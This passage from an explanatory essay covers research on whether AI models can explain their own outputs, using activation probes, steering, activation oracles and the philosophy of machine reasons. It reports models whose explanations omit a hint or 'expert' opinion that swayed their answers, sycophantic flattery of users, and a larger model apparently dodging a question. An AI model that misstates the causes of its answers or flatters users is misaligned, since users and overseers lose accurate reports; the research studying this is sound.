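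- **What does this pattern represent?** The model receives a pattern of activations and describes the text that produces it, such as "city names".
- **What would happen if these activations were different?** Researchers replace some activations for "Paris is the capital of" with those for "Rome is the capital of". The model predicts whether the answer changes, and to what.
- **Would the answer change without this part of the prompt?** The prompt is a multiple-choice question with a hint such as "Hint: B", and the model predicts the effect of the hint.

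They gave other models the same training to test whether a model has an advantage in explaining itself. The table gives scores out of 100 for describing patterns from Llama 3.1 8B. The training used isolated patterns, called features, so the last two columns show whether the skill carried over to other material.

| Explainer | New features | Whole activations | Differences between two activations |
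|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, the model itself | 76.2 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, a close relative | 77.0 | 49.3 | 32.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, with aligned activations | 74.1 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 70.3 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained, best of five tries | 40.1 | 43.3 | 21.0 |

The first column uses a different scoring method from the others, so scores are comparable only within a column. Every trained model did well on new features. On whole activations, Qwen's skill largely failed to carry over, and the trained Llama beat the untrained Llama by only about six points. Llama's advantage over Qwen was also larger with little training data. With 0.8% of the training features, Llama reached 71% of its final score on new features, while Qwen reached 35% of its own. Tests on Gemma 2 9B gave a similar pattern, except that a version trained to follow instructions explained the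 original model better than the original explained itself.

The other two questions gave larger gains. Here the model to explain was Qwen3 8B:

| Explainer | Effect of changed activations, exactly right | Effect of the hint, exactly right |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3 8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

The untrained Qwen predicted that the hint would change its answer in only 8.6% of cases, but the hint changed it in about half. Training Qwen on its own behaviour corrected most of this underestimate, which is encouraging because chains of thought often don't mention such hints.

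This is self-explanation only in a limited sense, because the explainer describes a frozen copy of the original model, not its own state after training. Llama 3 8B explained Llama 3.1 8B as well as that model explained itself, and Li and colleagues found that explainers generally did better the more their activations resembled the target's. The advantage seems to come from having similar internal representations, which a sister model can also have. Li and colleagues trained for each kind of question separately, so the results don't show that learning to answer one kind helps with another.

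None of the three questions is about a detail that the prompt left open. The hint is in the prompt, and in the first task someone else has to pick out the pattern to explain. But the training method requires only correct answers, and for defaults these are easy to get by running a prompt many times and counting the results. Li and colleagues suggest extending the method to what a model has inferred about its user, which would be another kind of unstated assumption.

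### When an explanation doesn't mention the cause

Eftekharizadeh (2026) argues in *What Would Falsify It?* that a model's explanation can leave out something that influenced its answer and still be connected to that influence. The computation behind the explanation may have used the influence even though the explanation doesn't mention it, or it may never have used it. Both would produce the same transcript, so reading more transcripts can't show which happened.

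Eftekharizadeh tested whether models mention an influence whose effect on their answers can be measured. Each prompt contained a multiple-choice question and a sentence saying that a domain expert had chosen a particular option, which was always wrong. In three small open models, the sentence raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. When asked why they had chosen it, the models mentioned the expert in 0.4% to 6.4% of explanations.

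Looking inside the network doesn't settle the matter automatically either, because results that seem to show use of the cause can have other explanations:

| Result | Why it looks like use of the cause | What the control found |
|---|---|---|
| Copying activations from the answering run into the explaining run shifted the explanation's word probabilities by 0.194 | The copied activations carry the expert's choice | Activations from a run in which the expert chose another option shifted them by 0.189 |
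| A pattern in the activations identified the expert's choice almost perfectly, and erasing it affected the explanation | The explanation seems to depend on that pattern | A pattern fitted to scrambled labels reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect |

The second result comes from Llama 3.2 3B, and even there the effect was only 0.28% as large as the effect of changing the expert's choice. A random pattern with similar statistical properties had a much smaller effect, so a researcher who used only that control would have accepted the result.

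Eftekharizadeh's standard therefore requires measuring how far an effect exceeds that of a control built the same way but without the identity of the supposed cause, and checking whether the two interventions changed the activations by similar amounts. A fourth model, Llama 3.2 1B, passed on one measure, but the real intervention there was about three times as large as one control and twelve times as large as the other. Passing is necessary but not sufficient to claim that the explanation used the cause. Failing means only that the claim is not established, since the explanation could have used the cause by a route that nobody tested.

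A reader could find the expert's opinion in the prompt, but an assumption about a doctor's sex may appear nowhere in the text. The same standard could still apply. Researchers could take an unfinished story that hasn't yet revealed the doctor's sex, ask the model about it in one copy, and have the model continue the story in many others. To count as introspection, the model's answer would have to predict those continuations better than another model could from the same text. Shifting the activations that represent sex would also have to change the answer and the continuations together, and clearly more than an equally large shift along a scrambled pattern would. If the doctor turned out to be a woman in half the continuations and a man in the other half, the accurate report would be that the model hadn't settled on either.

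## Can assumptions be read from the activations instead?

Researchers can also look for a model's assumptions in its activations instead of relying on the model's own account. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) found that the internal state of an open-source chatbot model contains information about the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. They designed a dashboard that shows users this information alongside the chat. Someone who had never mentioned their age could see from it that the chatbot's internal state was typical of conversations with teenagers.

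The chatbot doesn't write the dashboard's entries, so it can't have made them up afterwards. But a network can contain information that never affects its output. An entry is evidence that the model assumed something, in the causal sense, only if the model uses the internal state the entry was read from.

### Training a probe

The usual tool for reading activations is a probe, a small classifier that picks out one attribute. Zaleska and colleagues trained probes for details that the prompt leaves open, mainly in the image model Stable Diffusion 1.5:

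1. Generate many pictures from a prompt such as "a photo of a person". At each layer and step, save the activations, averaged over all the positions in the picture.
2. Have a separate program label each finished picture, for instance "man" or "woman".
3. For each layer and step, fit a formula that predicts the label from the activations.
4. Test the formula on pictures that played no part in the fitting.

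For a list of activations $h$, the formula is

$$P(\text{woman}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Fitting sets the weights $w$, one for each activation, and the constant $b$. In an invented example, the activations are 1.0 and 0.5, the weights are 2 and −1, and the constant is −0.5. The bracketed sum in the exponent is then 2.0 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1.0, so the probe gives a 73% probability that the finished picture will show a woman.

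A probe also has to beat a simple guess. If 90% of the pictures show men, a program that always answers "man" will be right 90% of the time without using any activations.

### Why steering is needed as well

An accurate probe may have found a by-product of the process that produces the output, in which case changing that by-product wouldn't change the output. The probe may also have found something that usually accompanies the attribute, such as long hair when the attribute is gender, instead of the attribute itself.

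Steering tests for this by changing the activations and letting the run continue. Zaleska and colleagues push them along the direction that the probe measures:

$$h' = h + \alpha\, \frac{w}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the size and sign of the push. In the invented case, a push of −1 lowers the probe's reading from 73% to about 23%. That change is guaranteed because the push follows the probe's weights, so the important question is whether the picture changes too.

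The table compares two places to apply the push: cross-attention layers, where each part of the picture draws on the words of the prompt, and self-attention layers, where the parts of the picture draw on one another. The numbers show how far the resulting pictures were from an even split between categories, so lower is better.

| Steering | Gender | Age | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.564 | 0.752 | 0.558 |
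| After cross-attention | 0.365 | 0.612 | 0.428 |
| After self-attention | 0.085 | 0.273 | 0.298 |

With two categories, a distance of 0.564 means a split of about 90 to 10, and 0.085 means about 56 to 44. Later parts of the network therefore use the activations that these probes read. Probes were also more accurate after self-attention layers.

Zaleska and colleagues suggest that, because the prompt doesn't mention sex, the first cues come from random noise, perhaps a hairstyle in one area and a trace of lipstick in another. In their account, the person's sex emerges as self-attention brings these cues into line to form one consistent person. The steering results fit this account, but they don't show the cues being reconciled.

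The choice of layers also matters. The larger model SDXL usually responds to "a photo of the USA president" with Donald Trump, Barack Obama or Joe Biden. Steering the 20 self-attention layers whose probes were most accurate produced Obama in 83 of 100 pictures. Steering 20 random layers did so in 51, and steering all 70 did so in 91 but altered the rest of the picture much more. Some of these pictures might have shown Obama without steering, so the difference between 83 and 51 is more informative than either number alone.

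Unprompted choices may also look different inside the network from prompted ones. Zaleska and colleagues compared pictures of men generated from "a photo of a person" with those generated from "a photo of a man". New probes correctly identified the prompt from the activations 62% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. For women the figure was 71%, and for younger people 89%. The researchers conclude that the two kinds of choice involve distinct mechanisms. That goes a little far, because a different prompt would change some activations even if the mechanism were the same. Probes trained on either kind of picture also balanced the sexes about equally well.

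### A good reader that steers badly

In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) at the research organisation Transluce found that success at reading a model's activations and success at steering the model with them do not always go together. They studied "user models", the information about a user that a language model's activations contain and that affects its replies. For example, if someone mentions the Eiffel Tower and then asks for the exchange rate with the dollar, the model gives the rate for the euro.

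Researchers training a reader to detect a model's assumptions about the user need labels for what the model assumes, which may differ from the user's true attributes. If a model responds to a man as though he were a woman, an accurate reader should output "woman". Choi and colleagues therefore labelled conversations by what the model's replies implied. For example, if the model recommended a dress for a friend's wedding, the label was "woman".

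Even this method can go wrong. Llama models asked to "write a story about me" almost always made the main character female, whoever the user was. The request produced a female character by default, so the character's gender didn't show what the model had picked up from the conversation. Two other requests avoided this problem for gender in the 8B model, but none was found for the 70B model.

Their reader was a second language model, called a decoder. It started as a copy of the chat model, received activations in place of some of its input words, and learned to answer questions about the user. On real conversations with Llama 3.1 8B, the decoder's answers matched the gender implied by the chat model's replies 73% of the time and the user's actual gender 61% of the time. When asked directly, the chat model gave the user's actual gender 56% of the time.

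With the 70B model, the decoder named the user's actual gender 47% of the time, no better than guessing between "man" and "woman". Asking the model directly was far less accurate, at 26% with an open question and 6% with multiple choice. Scores that low suggest that the larger model was avoiding the question, which is another reason not to rely on asking.

Choi and colleagues then tested whether the decoder had found something the chat model used. They adjusted the activations in 20 small steps to change the decoder's answer from, say, "female" to "male", then put the adjusted activations back into the chat model and examined its replies. They tried this with a decoder that read a single middle layer and a version that read every layer. Neither was clearly better at reading the activations. Adjustments made with the single-layer version changed the decoder's answer but had much less effect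 on the chat model's behaviour. Those made with the every-layer version steered the replies well for most attributes.

A developer who had tested only reading would have had no reason to prefer either decoder. Training data made a similar difference. A decoder trained on an older, more general set of questions read one collection of conversations almost perfectly but steered worse than decoders trained on questions about users.

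In another test, the researchers strengthened a few units that earlier analysis had linked to a country (14 units for France, for example). The chat model's replies shifted towards that country, and so did both decoders' answers, though neither decoder had trained on such changes. This is good evidence that the decoders respond to states that affect the model's replies. Choi and colleagues still warn that passing both tests wouldn't identify the model's "true" representation of the user, and that there may not be one.

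### Asking what the user wants

The dashboard concerns who the user is. In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) studied what models assume the user wants. They suspected that sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily, arises partly because models treat requests for information as requests for reassurance.

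The researchers first asked models directly about their assumptions. In one prompt, they asked for the three most likely "mental models" of the user, with a probability for each, and then a reply. In one case, someone who parked in spaces reserved for expectant mothers asked whether this was wrong. GPT-4o gave a 50% probability that the user was annoyed at the signs, 30% that they wanted justification and 20% that they were rebelling against rules. For questions about personal dilemmas and conflicts, "seeking validation" was the most common two-word phrase in the models' assumptions.

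A second prompt asked for scores between 0 and 1 on nine points, including whether the user wanted emotional support, wanted information, or was in the right. These scores made it possible to train probes. For each user message, the researchers averaged Llama's activations over all the words at one layer, then fitted a linear formula to predict the score. They measured the fit with

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

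where $y_i$ is the stated score for message $i$, $\hat{y}_i$ is the probe's prediction and $\bar{y}$ is the average score. Always predicting the average gives 0, and perfect prediction gives 1. The mean was 0.64 for Llama 70B and 0.50 for Llama 8B. For emotional support on the 70B model it was 0.91.

Some of that success may come from recognizing the type of message. The messages came from very different collections, and the average emotional-support score was 0.67 for posts asking "am I in the wrong?" but about 0.05 for trivia questions, so a probe that could only distinguish personal posts from quiz questions would do well. Cheng and colleagues therefore also tested the probes within each collection. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the 70B probes averaged between 0.81 and 0.85 at separating high scores from low ones, so they had learned more than the type of message.

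### Steering flattery

Cheng and colleagues then added each probe's direction to the activations at several positive and negative strengths while the model wrote its reply. A language model rated the replies from 1 to 5 for three kinds of sycophancy: emotional validation, indirectness, and acceptance of the user's framing.

Steering with each of the seven emotional support probes, across the two Llama models, changed validation as predicted. Replies became more validating the further the researchers steered in the positive direction, and less validating when they steered the other way. Steering towards the assumption that the user wanted information made replies less validating and slightly reduced acceptance of the user's framing. It had little effect on factual errors, which is unsurprising because changing what the model assumes about the user can't supply knowledge it lacks.

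For comparison, the researchers trained probes on sycophancy itself. These also changed the level of flattery, but an automatic measure of reply quality sometimes fell by half or more. The largest fall with the assumption probes was about 10%, which suggests that they detected something more specific than a general tendency to write pleasing replies.

Other results are harder to reconcile with the probes' labels. Steering towards "the user wants objectivity" made replies more indirect, the opposite of what the researchers expected. Two probes labelled "the user wants practical help" had opposite effects on Llama 70B, so the label is an unreliable guide to what a direction does. Steering more strongly with the probe trained on Gemini's scores lowered validation, while doing so with the one trained on Llama's own scores raised it.

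### Self-knowledge or features of the prompt?

It would be natural to conclude that Llama had assumptions, reported them accurately, and acted on them. The experiments support a weaker claim.

Asking a model to write down scores for its assumptions before answering changed its replies, which were as sycophantic as usual or more so. Cheng and colleagues take this as a sign that assumptions shape behaviour, and written assumptions evidently can. But a model that writes "the user is seeking validation" then has those words in its input, much as an image model has a rewritten prompt. The effect doesn't show that the same assumption shapes the model's answers when nobody asks for it.

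The probes also worked across models. In many cases, one model wrote the scores and the researchers predicted them from another model's activations:

| Model that wrote the scores | Predicted from Llama 70B | Predicted from Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4o | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Llama 70B | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Llama 8B | not tested | 0.72 |

Llama 70B's activations predicted Gemini's scores nearly as well as Llama 70B's own, and Llama 8B's activations predicted its own scores worst of all. Cheng and colleagues plausibly attribute the Llama 8B result to the poor quality of its scores. But Gemini has no access to Llama's activations. Both models receive the user's message, so the probes probably detect features of the message that any competent reader would notice, such as distress or a request for reassurance. The steering shows that such features can still affect the reply,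 but the results can be explained without assuming that a model has special information about itself.

The researchers also tested whether steering the state that a probe reads changes the stated scores, as it should if the scores are introspective. The scores changed as expected for 17 of 27 probes on Llama 70B and 15 of 36 on Llama 8B. For the others, either the model's statement depended on something else or the probe had found the wrong direction in the activations.

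Cheng and colleagues write that steering "does not establish a unique internal assumption state", because the directions might capture correlated features of language or miss the real cause. They use "assumptions" as shorthand and do not claim that models have beliefs.

Whether an assumption about the user is right depends on what the user wants, and people may want different things from an AI than from another person. For questions phrased to seek reassurance, one group judged what the asker was seeking when no AI was involved, and 94% of their judgements were comfort or reassurance. Another group judged what they would expect to receive from an AI, and the figure was 58%. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a person might want comfort from a chatbot without expecting any. A broader test asked both groups about the writer's intent, and people again associated messages to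 an AI more with information and practical help.

### Questioning a half-finished picture

A probe tests for one property, which a researcher has to choose in advance. This is a serious drawback for annotation, because a prompt leaves far more unspecified than anyone could list. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, so a user could ask it about anything. The Transluce decoder is an example for text.

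Yamamoto and colleagues built an oracle for the image model Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. A small network compresses the image model's activations for 1,024 patches of the picture into 64 vectors. These vectors replace 64 placeholder tokens in the input of Llama 3.1 8B, and a question in ordinary words follows. They trained a separate oracle for each of steps 6, 13 and 21 of the image model's 28, using about 2.5 million question-answer pairs from 500,000 pictures.

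Some questions were about details in the prompt, and the rest were about details the prompt left out. For example, the prompt for the letter A gave no colour, so the question was what colour the letter was, and the finished picture showed the answer. The researchers removed questions that another model could answer correctly and confidently without seeing the picture.

They then tested the oracle on 1,000 new prompts. The table shows how often each method correctly answered questions about omitted details at step 6, when the picture is still very blurred.

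| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| Oracle | 66.6% |
| Vision model shown the picture as estimated at step 6 | 43.5% |
| Oracle given activations from other pictures | 37.5% |
| Oracle given no activations | 35.9% |

The last row shows how much the oracle could guess from the question alone, so its advantage of about 31 percentage points over that row comes from the activations. The oracle also beat a language model that had the prompt and a vision model that had both the prompt and the blurred picture, so access to the prompt doesn't explain the advantage.

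### When each detail becomes readable

Yamamoto and colleagues sorted the omitted details into 12 categories. Layout, lighting and viewpoint were readable early, and clothing, hair and colours later. Among the later categories, accuracy on materials and colours rose mostly between steps 6 and 13, and accuracy on the number of objects mostly between steps 13 and 21.

Annotations could follow this order. After six of the 28 steps, a system could show the user that the doctor will be indoors and seen from the front, and the user could stop the run early. A reliable annotation of the coat's colour would have to come later.

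But the image model may settle a detail at a different step from the one at which an oracle can read it. As Yamamoto and colleagues point out, a wrong answer at step 6 may mean that the information isn't there or that the oracle failed to find it. A right answer is also ambiguous, because the half-finished picture at step 6 may largely determine the finished one. An oracle with nearly 200 million adjustable weights might then compute the result itself, before the image model has computed any state that represents it. A simple probe is less able to do this.

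None of the 12 categories is specifically about a person's apparent sex, so the results don't show the timing for that. Zaleska and colleagues started steering sex, age and race only once their probes were clearly more accurate than guessing, but their model was older and its steps aren't directly comparable.

### Swapping parts of the network

The second test is as necessary for the oracle as it is for a probe. Yamamoto and colleagues applied it by training small additions to the image model's weights until the oracle gave a desired answer, such as "Pencil" to a question about the medium. They tried this with eight attributes, including watercolour style, rain and low evening sunlight. Under a strict limit on how much else in the picture could change, 41% of the pictures acquired the attribute, compared with 16% when a vision model replaced the oracle.

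They also used the oracle to find which parts of the network matter most for an attribute. They divided most of the image model into 1,375 components and ran the model twice from the same noise, with prompts that differed in one detail, such as "red door" and "blue door". For each component, they calculated how far the difference in its output between the runs would move the oracle's answer from one colour to the other. They then copied the outputs of the highest-ranked components from one run into the other, much as the FairFlow experiment did with single layers.

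| Components replaced | Ranked with the oracle | Ranked with a vision model | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 56% | 33% | 8% |
| 8 | 65% | 39% | 9% |
| 16 | 81% | 59% | 9% |
| 32 | 86% | 60% | 13% |

The numbers show how often the attribute changed in 80 attempts per case. Replacing the components the oracle picked, fewer than 3% of the total, usually changed the attribute, while replacing the same number of random components rarely did. The oracle had evidently identified parts of the network that affect the picture.

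But these prompts named the attribute, as those in *Strike a POSE* did, so the swap doesn't show how the network produces a blue door when the prompt mentions no colour. Comparing "a photo of a man" with "a photo of a person" gives some reason to think the process could differ in that case.

A smaller experiment partly addresses this gap. The researchers used prompts that left the attribute open and steered only the eight highest-ranked components. The desired attribute appeared in 34% of pictures, compared with 17% when they steered eight components ranked for a different attribute and 8% when they steered eight random ones. For a blue door, the figures were 33%, 25% and 10%. So the components that matter for a stated colour also have some influence on an unstated one, but for the door they were only slightly more effective than components chosen for a different attribute.

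### An oracle's answer is also generated text

These results come from one image model, with one training run for each oracle. An AI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, wrote most of the training questions and answers and judged the results. Yamamoto and colleagues repeated the judging at step 6 with Gemini 3.8 Flash, and its verdicts matched Luna's on more than 90% of the oracle's answers, but they didn't check either model's verdicts against human judgments. An oracle works best near the step it was trained for, and training each one took more than eight days on a single processor.

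Even a well-tested oracle is a language model that generates its answers one token at a time. At step 6 it was wrong about a third of the omitted details, and its wrong answers may be worded just like its right ones. When given no activations, it still answered, and guessed correctly more than a third of the time. A note based on an oracle's answers should therefore present them as predictions about the picture, with a measured error rate, rather than as statements by the image model.

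Yamamoto and colleagues also trained the oracle only on questions that could be answered from the finished picture, and discarded answers such as "unknown", which would sometimes be the accurate answer. If someone asked at step 6 whether the doctor would be a man or a woman, and neither was determined yet, the oracle would probably still name one.

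## Does a model have reasons or intentions to report?

Suppose an activation oracle reads "woman" from a system's internal state partway through drawing a doctor, and changing that state turns the doctor into a man. The state therefore helped cause the picture. But a user who asks "Why a woman?" usually wants to know the system's reason for drawing one. Sarkar objected that a model has no access to the facts needed to answer. A more radical objection is that those facts don't exist. On this view, the model applied learned weights to an input, so even perfect access to its own workings would not reveal a reason.

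### Justifying an action and explaining it

*Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) uses a distinction from moral philosophy between two meanings of "reason". A normative reason counts in favour of an action, whether or not anyone acts on it. A motivating reason is what moves someone to act. In the paper's example, John thinks he may have caught a blood-borne disease. He donates blood because the donation service will test it and tell him the result, which is easier than seeing his doctor. That motivating reason explains what he did, but it doesn't justify putting other people at risk when his doctor could have done the same test.

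Suppose a chatbot writes, "I made the doctor a woman because many doctors are women." Anyone who knows the figures and the purpose of the picture can judge whether this is a good normative reason, and the judgment would be the same if a coin toss had decided the doctor's sex. As a motivating reason, the statement is a claim about what led the system to draw a woman, and that claim could be false even if the justification is good.

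In *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963), the philosopher Donald Davidson influentially argued that when a person has several reasons for an action, the one they acted on is the one that caused it. Such a reason combines wanting something with believing that the action will help to achieve it. Suppose John also wants to help patients and believes that donated blood helps them. He then has two reasons to donate, but if only the wish for a convenient test caused him to get into the van, that was the reason he acted on.

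Davidson later pointed out that a want and a belief can cause what someone does without being the reason they did it. Suppose a climber wants to be rid of the weight of another man on the rope and knows that letting go would achieve this. The thought unnerves the climber so much that his grip loosens and the other man falls. The want and the belief caused the fall, but the climber didn't drop the man for that reason. They have to cause the action in the right way, and Davidson doubted that anyone could fully specify that way.

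Babic and colleagues argue that people affected by an algorithm's decisions are owed normative reasons, and that motivating reasons are usually unavailable. An appeal court similarly reviews the reasons a judge gave without investigating what motivated the judge. This approach suits someone who wants to know whether their place in a kidney queue is fair, but it is less useful for predicting what an image generator will draw next, because a good justification need not influence the next picture.

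### The argument from weights

The objection can be set out in three steps:

1. The weights, the input, the settings and the random numbers together determine the output.
2. If they determine the output, the model didn't produce it for a reason.
3. So a model's statement that it did something "because" of some consideration is never true as a motivating reason.

Step 1 is correct, apart from the rounding differences between servers. The problem is step 2. A neuroscientist could in principle describe John's walk to the van as a series of nerve cells firing, each caused by chemistry and signals from other cells, without mentioning a wish for a blood test. If a complete description in lower-level terms ruled out reasons, John wouldn't have any either. Someone who accepts that John has reasons but denies that a model can have them needs to explain why the difference between neurons and weights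 matters, not just point out that the model runs on weights.

Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, make a related argument for describing language models at a higher level than token prediction. People who say that a model only predicts the next token could go further and say that it only multiplies numbers. They stop at tokens because developers trained the model to predict tokens. But developers then train it further to answer questions and give advice, so the same reasoning supports describing it in those terms. The paper compares this to Play-Doh, which began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy when its makers started adapting it for play. It also asks why a model trained on baseball answers questions about pitchers well and questions about whisking eggs badly. Saying that the model predicts tokens doesn't explain the difference, because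 it predicts tokens in both cases.

In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) use the term "redescription fallacy" for the mistake of treating the objective that shaped a system in training as a complete account of what the system does.

The argument from weights holds for purely random draws, which give no reason for "she" rather than "he". The same is true when a person tosses a coin. The person may have a good reason to toss it, and a developer may have a good reason to make a program pick the doctor's sex at random, but neither reason favours the particular result.

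### What a defender of reasons still has to show

Rejecting step 2 doesn't establish that models have reasons. Rivers and pocket calculators also have complete physical descriptions, and we don't conclude from this that they act for reasons. Something can also have a function without having motives, as Play-Doh does. Someone who says that a model made the doctor a woman for a reason needs evidence specific to that model.

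On Davidson's account, that evidence would have to identify something that works like a goal, something that works like a belief about how to achieve it, and a causal route from both to the output. The output should also change sensibly when the belief changes. Suppose an agent books the Malone's branch on the high street and says it chose that branch because it is closest to the family's home. If a researcher reruns the request with a home address nearer another branch, the agent should book that one instead. If it books the high street branch whatever the address, closeness wasn't its reason, even though closeness would have justified the first booking.

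Steering experiments on image models and chatbots provide part of this evidence, since they show that some internal states cause outputs. They don't show that such a state is a goal or a belief, or that it causes the output in the right way, which the climber's thought did not do even though it caused a result.

### Text without an author's intent

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Bender, Gebru and colleagues, makes the best-known case against attributing intentions to language models. It argues that when people talk, they try to work out what each other mean from their shared situation and guesses about each other's beliefs. Readers interpret a model's text the same way, so the sense that an author meant something by it comes from them. In the paper's account, the model learned only from the form of text, and its training never involved having a thought and wanting someone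 to recognise it.

This argument is stronger than the one from weights because it identifies something specific that is missing, and it can be tested against evidence. If a model represents what a speaker wants and uses that representation to choose its words, it has at least part of what was said to be missing. *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) argues that models sometimes infer the approximate beliefs and intentions of the person who wrote a text, and that these inferences partly cause what the models write.

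An inferred intention still belongs to the author whom the model represents. In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), Murray Shanahan allows everyday remarks such as "my phone thinks we're in the car park", because nobody takes them literally enough to ask the phone to try harder. With chatbots, people do take such remarks literally. Shanahan doesn't rule out that a system built on a language model could one day merit talk of beliefs and intentions. For now, such words can describe the character the model plays, according to the later account of role play that Shanahan wrote with McDonell and Reynolds.

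We can discuss Hamlet's reasons for delaying his revenge without thinking that the ink on the page has any. Similarly, a model playing a thoughtful assistant may write "I made the doctor a woman to avoid a stereotype" because such an assistant would say that. Unlike Hamlet's reasons, though, the character's reason might affect what the model writes. If the model represents its character as wanting to avoid stereotypes before it starts a story, that representation could affect who appears in the story. Experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

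### The intentional stance

We can predict a chess computer's next move by assuming that it wants to win, knows the rules and the position, and will choose a good move. This is much easier than tracing its circuits, which is rarely practical. Daniel Dennett called this method the intentional stance. He held that predicting a system's behaviour well in this way is enough to make the system "in the fullest sense of the word a believer", in a passage quoted in *AI Wellbeing* (2025).

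Lederman and Mahowald apply this to language models in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024). They argue that models' ability to use new names to refer to things is easier to explain by attributing beliefs, desires and intentions to the models than by citing the details of their implementation. If having such attitudes is just a matter of behaving in ways the attitudes explain well, this is evidence that models have them.

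The stance makes predictions, so it can fail. If an image generator drew a doctor as a woman because it wanted to avoid stereotypes, it should also draw pilots and judges as women, and nurses as men. If it instead draws doctors and nurses as women and nearly everyone else as men, the supposed desire predicts its pictures badly, and a table of counts by occupation predicts them better. The stance also explains little about a generator that draws doctors as women in 30% of runs, because no belief or wish makes 30% the rational proportion.

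Chatbots are a harder case. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) finds the stance often useful for them, but notes that a change of context easily alters their beliefs, and that they readily take a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. When a chatbot asserts something false, an observer may not be able to tell whether it is lying, mistaken or playing a role, because each explanation fits the same sentence but attributes different beliefs to the chatbot.

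### Reading attitudes from the inside

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, looks for attitudes such as beliefs in a system's internal workings as well as its behaviour. Standing beliefs, such as that Paris is the capital of France, would be encoded in the weights, and judgements active at a particular moment would be in the activations. On this view, the fact that a model only applies learned weights doesn't show that it lacks beliefs, because many of its beliefs would be stored in those weights.

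Chalmers proposes a "thought log", a running record of a system's most relevant attitudes. In a chess example, the log lists the goal of winning, a judgement with probability 0.8 that a certain move will win, the goal of making that move, and then the move. A further version, "reason logging", would link each attitude to any earlier ones that played a substantial part in forming it. When people ask why the doctor in a picture is a woman, they want something close to a reason log for the picture.

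Current methods are a long way from this. A probe that detects "woman" finds a concept, but it doesn't show that the system represents the complete proposition that the doctor is a woman, or what attitude the system takes to that proposition. The system might judge it true, aim to make it true, or merely suppose it for the task. Chalmers discusses an experiment in which researchers altered a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The altered model advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, as a person with that belief would. But when given "Rome has a tower called", it didn't supply "the Eiffel Tower", so the altered state had only some of the effects of a human belief.

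Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, point out that a system might accept a claim without believing it. A person accepts a claim when they treat it as good enough to act on for a particular purpose, as an architect might accept that a client has two children to start drawing. Unlike belief, which follows the evidence, acceptance varies with the practical stakes. Friedman and Duede doubt that existing probes can tell the two apart, and recommend watching how a system behaves as the stakes and the evidence change. The distinction matters especially for stated assumptions, because "I assumed the doctor was a woman" is most naturally a report of acceptance and could be true of a system that believed nothing about the doctor.

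Chalmers also allows for weaker, "generalized" attitudes that don't require a mind. In this sense even a thermostat represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has the goal of 70. This lets engineers continue their work without settling whether machines have minds. But showing that a model has a goal in this sense establishes much less than most people would assume from the word, and a user who reads "I wanted to" beside a picture will probably take it in the stronger sense.

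### Image models, chatbots and agents

The case for having reasons is weakest for a plain diffusion model. It may represent a woman partway through generating an image, but experiments on such models haven't identified a goal that drawing a woman would serve, or a belief that drawing one would serve that goal. The developer may have had reasons for training the model to draw varied people, and its tendency to draw women can result from that training without the model having those reasons itself.

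A chatbot has more to examine. Friedman and Duede describe work by the philosopher Iwan Williams on whether internal states of language models resemble intentions. One kind of state represents a task that the model has picked up from examples. Another represents words that it may soon write, such as the rhyme at the end of a line. Williams compared both kinds with features that philosophers attribute to human intentions:

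| Feature of an intention | Result for the models' states |
|---|---|
| Works to bring about what it represents | Plausibly present |
| Can concern a later outcome | Present, at least ten tokens ahead |
| Can be satisfied in many ways | Present |
| Settles the matter and resists reconsideration | Partly present |
| Constrains other intentions within a plan | Partly present |

The fourth result concerns how rival plans persist. A model that is going to end a line with "hat" may also keep "cat" active, and "cat" can influence the words that lead up to the rhyme. Williams concludes that if these states are intentions, they are intentions in a different sense from ours. Friedman and Duede reply that people also choose a plan partly because it leaves a good alternative open. Their reply weakens the contrast between models and people, though a person with a backup plan can usually say which plan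 is the backup.

The case that a model has reasons or intentions to report is strongest for an agent that uses tools. *AI Wellbeing* discusses an experiment in which a language model ran simulated characters. The initial description of one character included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The characters consult their goals when deciding whether to pay attention to something new. The goal is therefore a sentence that the system reads before it acts, and researchers can delete it to see whether the party planning stops. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) argues more generally that once a model can use tools and see the results, predicting the next token can amount to following a policy for choosing actions.

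Behaviour that no one has written out can also be evidence of a goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tested an agent that had to reach a target square on a grid. The agent did worse as the grids became harder, but its performance held up under changes that didn't affect a grid's difficulty. An agent that had only memorised routes would probably do worse after such changes. The result supports attributing to the agent the goal of reaching the square, at least in Chalmers's generalized sense. It doesn't show that the agent's explanation of a particular turn would be right.

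Most image-generation products combine a language model with a diffusion model. If the language model is instructed to "show varied people" and adds "a woman" to a prompt, the instruction could be its reason, just as the party was the agent's reason. The diffusion model that then draws the woman has no such reason.

### People who give the wrong cause

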